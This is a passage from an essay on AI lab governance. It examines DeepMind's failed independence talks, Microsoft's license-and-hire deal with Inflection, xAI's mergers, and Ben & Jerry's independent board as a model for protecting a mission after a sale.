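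Press reports in 2021 said that DeepMind had settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying stock. Its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails. Under the plan, Alphabet would have kept paying for the research in return for an exclusive license to the results, but could not have used them for weapons or surveillance. This resembles OpenAI's early license to Microsoft, which excluded AGI.

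Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to The Verge, The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Google wrote off £1.1 billion in loans to it. The founders could have resigned and taken colleagues with them, but they would have left behind the code, the computers and the budget. Google also had a reasonable objection to the plan, because it had bought the lab and would have kept funding it without controlling it.

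In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and had more staff and more influence over Google's products than he would have had at an independent lab. The unit also became responsible for Gemini, the family of models on which Google's AI business depends.

The table separates what Google and DeepMind reportedly signed from what one of them only proposed or announced.

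| Promise or plan | Was it a contract? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board with control over AGI | Reportedly yes, but unpublished | It met once at most, according to public accounts |
| No military use | The founders called it a term of the sale; the wording is unknown | In 2025 Google dropped a similar public pledge that covered the whole company |
| Separate company with independent trustees | No, the two sides never completed an agreement | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
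| Review by a board of mostly Google executives | No, this was company policy | Google can change it |
| Day-to-day independence in London | No contract is public | It largely ended with the 2023 merger |

The military pledge comes closest to testing what the founders would have done with more power. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but it removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. An independent DeepMind might therefore have dropped the restriction too, although its trustees could have objected.

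In August 2026 Hassabis handed over the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a PBC. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, so it is funding a degree of independence that it refused DeepMind. Discovery Loop's freedom will depend partly on the terms of the investment and the cloud contract.

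### Isomorphic Labs

DeepMind did spin out one company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021, the year the talks failed. It uses AI to discover drugs, building on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Isomorphic became a separate company under Alphabet, and Hassabis, who ran it alongside DeepMind, still leads it.

In January 2024 Isomorphic announced partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, which paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay nearly $3 billion if the work succeeds. In March 2025 Isomorphic raised $600 million in its first round with outside investors. Thrive Capital, which also backs OpenAI, led the round, and Alphabet contributed. The announcement didn't describe any independent trustees or limits on Alphabet's control. Alphabet was evidently willing to share a subsidiary's profits with outsiders, which DeepMind's founders had not asked for,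 but there is no sign that it gave up control.

Isomorphic's commercial interests have affected what DeepMind publishes. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but when it and Isomorphic described AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024, they did not release the code and instead offered a free website with limits on commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. A DeepMind research leader told Nature that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. DeepMind released the code that November, for non-commercial use only. When a lab and its spin-off have the same owner, and for years the same chief executive, nobody has a clear duty to argue for the lab's side.

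### How Microsoft took in Inflection's staff

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company hires a lab's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The best-documented example is Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection, a public benefit corporation that had built a chatbot called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded Inflection in 2022, and investors had valued it at $4 billion.

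According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the deal had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost all of them accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Microsoft bought a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property.
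- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring, in return for a separate payment.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed some restrictions on its use.
- Some of the departing employees would help Inflection with technical problems during a transition period.

The CMA redacted the amounts, but Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the license and $33 million for the waiver. The estimate in the title also includes pay for Suleyman and his colleagues. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes of The Information, who first reported the payment, wrote that Inflection had 70 employees, so the $653 million comes to more than $9 million per employee.

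Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reports that Inflection's investors made a profit. Those in the first round of $225 million received 1.5 times their investment, and those in the later round of $1.3 billion received 1.1 times.

Paying every investor at those rates would cost about $1.77 billion (1.5 × $225 million + 1.1 × $1.3 billion), but Fast Company saw a document in which Inflection expected to pay out only $380 million. Microsoft was itself an investor and may not have needed a payout. Some of the money may have come from elsewhere, since Daily Maverick (2024) reports that Inflection was seeking a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave.

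Hoffman was a director of both Inflection and Microsoft and wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome". He may have stayed out of both boards' decisions, but his two roles show why a company in this position needs directors with no stake in the buyer.

Inflection kept its technology, its chatbot Pi and its corporate form, and hired a new chief executive, Sean White. Five months later it announced a limit on how much free users could talk to Pi, to save computing power. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes a company that had moved to practical tools for businesses and focused "less on chasing superintelligence".

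### Why the charter stayed behind

A PBC's charter binds its directors, but not employees who leave for another company. Inflection's team had set out to create "a personal AI for everyone", and the CMA found that they continued at least part of that work at Microsoft. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, so its directors had no duty to Inflection's public benefit. The team could therefore move the work there without anyone removing Inflection's PBC status or amending its charter.

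Inflection's directors still had a license and a waiver to sell. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the license so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. If the board had refused both, Microsoft could have hired the staff anyway, but Inflection could have sued over trade secrets or the mass hiring.

In the invented company from earlier, a charity appoints all seven directors. Suppose a buyer offers jobs to the whole research team. The charity can refuse to sell the company, but it can't stop the researchers from leaving. Its directors can hold out for a better price for the license or a condition such as continued publication of safety research. If they ask for too much, the buyer may hire the team anyway and accept the legal risk. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 was more threatening because Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's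 technology.

Google's deal with Character.AI, another chatbot company, left more of the original business in place. In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and took a non-exclusive license. It reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, which bought out investors at about two and a half times the company's previous valuation. Only about 30 of roughly 130 employees moved to Google. Character.AI kept its users but soon stopped training its own large models. Its investors did far better than Inflection's, but both companies gave up most of the ambitious research that had attracted their founders.

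### What regulators did

Microsoft argued that the Inflection deal was not a merger. It said that individual employees had chosen to resign and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting. Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

The CMA disagreed. UK merger law applies to business activities rather than legal entities, and the CMA thought a model or chatbot soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. It concluded that hiring the core team would have made the deal a merger even without the license. Microsoft had gained a group with shared projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring people one at a time.

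The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had very few UK users and competitors didn't see Inflection as much of a threat. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but Inflection was below its usual size thresholds. Seven member states asked it to investigate anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from states that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. Germany's competition authority said that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to intervene.

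In the United States, press reports said that the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the Inflection deal in 2024 and that the Justice Department was examining the Character.AI deal in 2025. Neither inquiry stopped the staff from moving. Unlike corporate law, competition law can still apply to a team after it moves to a new company, but competition authorities look at whether customers will have less choice. They probably wouldn't protect a lab with a strict mission and few customers.

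### xAI and a founder on both sides

Google and DeepMind's founders had different interests to negotiate over, but Elon Musk controlled the companies on both sides when xAI merged with X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026.

The first merger valued xAI at $80 billion and the social network X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. The second valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, which gave them about a fifth of the combined company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI's parent owed billions of dollars and had little revenue, and that much of this revenue came from Musk's other businesses.

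A founder can gain from such a merger if it overvalues the lab. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a buyer worth $900 million and 60% of a lab worth $100 million, and the merger values the lab at $300 million. The lab's owners get a quarter of a combined company that is really worth $1 billion, so they receive $250 million for a lab worth $100 million. The founder gains $90 million as an owner of the lab and loses $60 million as an owner of the buyer. The buyer's other shareholders lose $90 million. No public evidence shows that SpaceX overpaid for xAI, but boards normally take precautions because of this risk.

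The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' legal liability, lists what shareholders would ordinarily expect if the companies were public: a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, opinions on the price, a stockholder vote and a full account of the board's discussions. Musk completed the merger while both companies were private. Parts of it went through new companies in Nevada, where shareholders have to show more serious misconduct than in Delaware. According to the blog, the merger was likely to attract more scrutiny once SpaceX had public investors. But SpaceX's bylaws send most shareholder disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court and bar class actions, so the scrutiny may lead to few lawsuits.

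xAI had already given up its PBC status in 2024, so by the time of either merger its directors had no legal duty to a public benefit. Some of its language did survive. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration statement for its 2026 listing, includes understanding "the true nature of the universe" in the company's mission, alongside making life multiplanetary. Musk's votes let him decide what this means in practice, and shareholders who think he has neglected it can do little except sell.

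Many of the people who might have objected from inside have left. The D&O Diary reported that about half of xAI's twelve co-founders remained soon after the merger. By June, a shareholder group was complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of the co-founders had left, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

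### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has twice sued its buyer over a promise of independence, which no AI lab has done. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. Because Ben & Jerry's was known for political campaigns, the merger agreement created a board with a majority of members who were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors.

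The agreement gave this board primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board. Unilever also had to keep donating to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Unlike DeepMind's agreement with Google, these terms are public.

For about twenty years the two sides mostly avoided serious conflict. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. The board considered this a matter of social mission, but Unilever treated the resulting problem as operational. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who continued selling in the settlements.

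The board sued within a week and later accused Unilever of freezing directors' pay to pressure them. In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the sale, finding the predicted harm to the brand too speculative. The two sides settled that December. The sale stood, but according to the board's later court filings, Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission and to pay human rights groups of the board's choice.

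In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by blocking statements in support of Palestinians. It later also accused Unilever of stopping the company from criticizing Donald Trump and of deciding to remove the company's chief executive, David Stever, over his support for the mission. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025 and said the company had lost its independence.

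Unilever then separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's in December 2025. The agreement had let the independent directors choose their successors, but that month Magnum removed three of them, including the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, by introducing a nine-year limit on directors' terms.

In June 2026 the other founder, Ben Cohen, accused Magnum of destroying the brand by silencing Ben & Jerry's criticism of Trump. Magnum replied that the brand was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). In July the foundation warned that it might have to stop operating unless Magnum restored its funding (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Magnum said it was committed to providing the money.

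On August 21 a federal judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit but let claims about payments and governance continue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Ten days later, Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* that three new independent directors had joined, with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behavior as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). These allegations come from one side of a bitter dispute.

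The written agreement gave the Ben & Jerry's board much more power than DeepMind's founders ever had. The directors could take a position Unilever disliked, argue in court that Unilever had broken a specific clause, and win new commitments in a settlement. The lawsuits also put Unilever's conduct on the public record, whereas almost everything known about DeepMind's negotiations comes from leaks and memoirs.

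The agreement failed where Unilever or Magnum controlled something the board needed. It separated mission from operations without saying who would decide matters that involved both, and Unilever could act on its own reading while the board waited for a judge. An AI lab would have the same difficulty with a model release, which is both a safety decision and a business decision. A better agreement would name someone to settle quickly who has the authority to decide, and would forbid the owner to act in the meantime.

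The board also depended on its owner for money. Before the sale closes, while it still has bargaining power, a lab could ask the buyer to put several years of directors' pay and legal fees into a separate account. The rules on who may be a director also need to be protected before the sale. Unilever's agreement lasted through a change of owner, but most of those who fought to enforce it did not keep their seats. Mishra (2026), in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, describes the plaintiffs as former directors.
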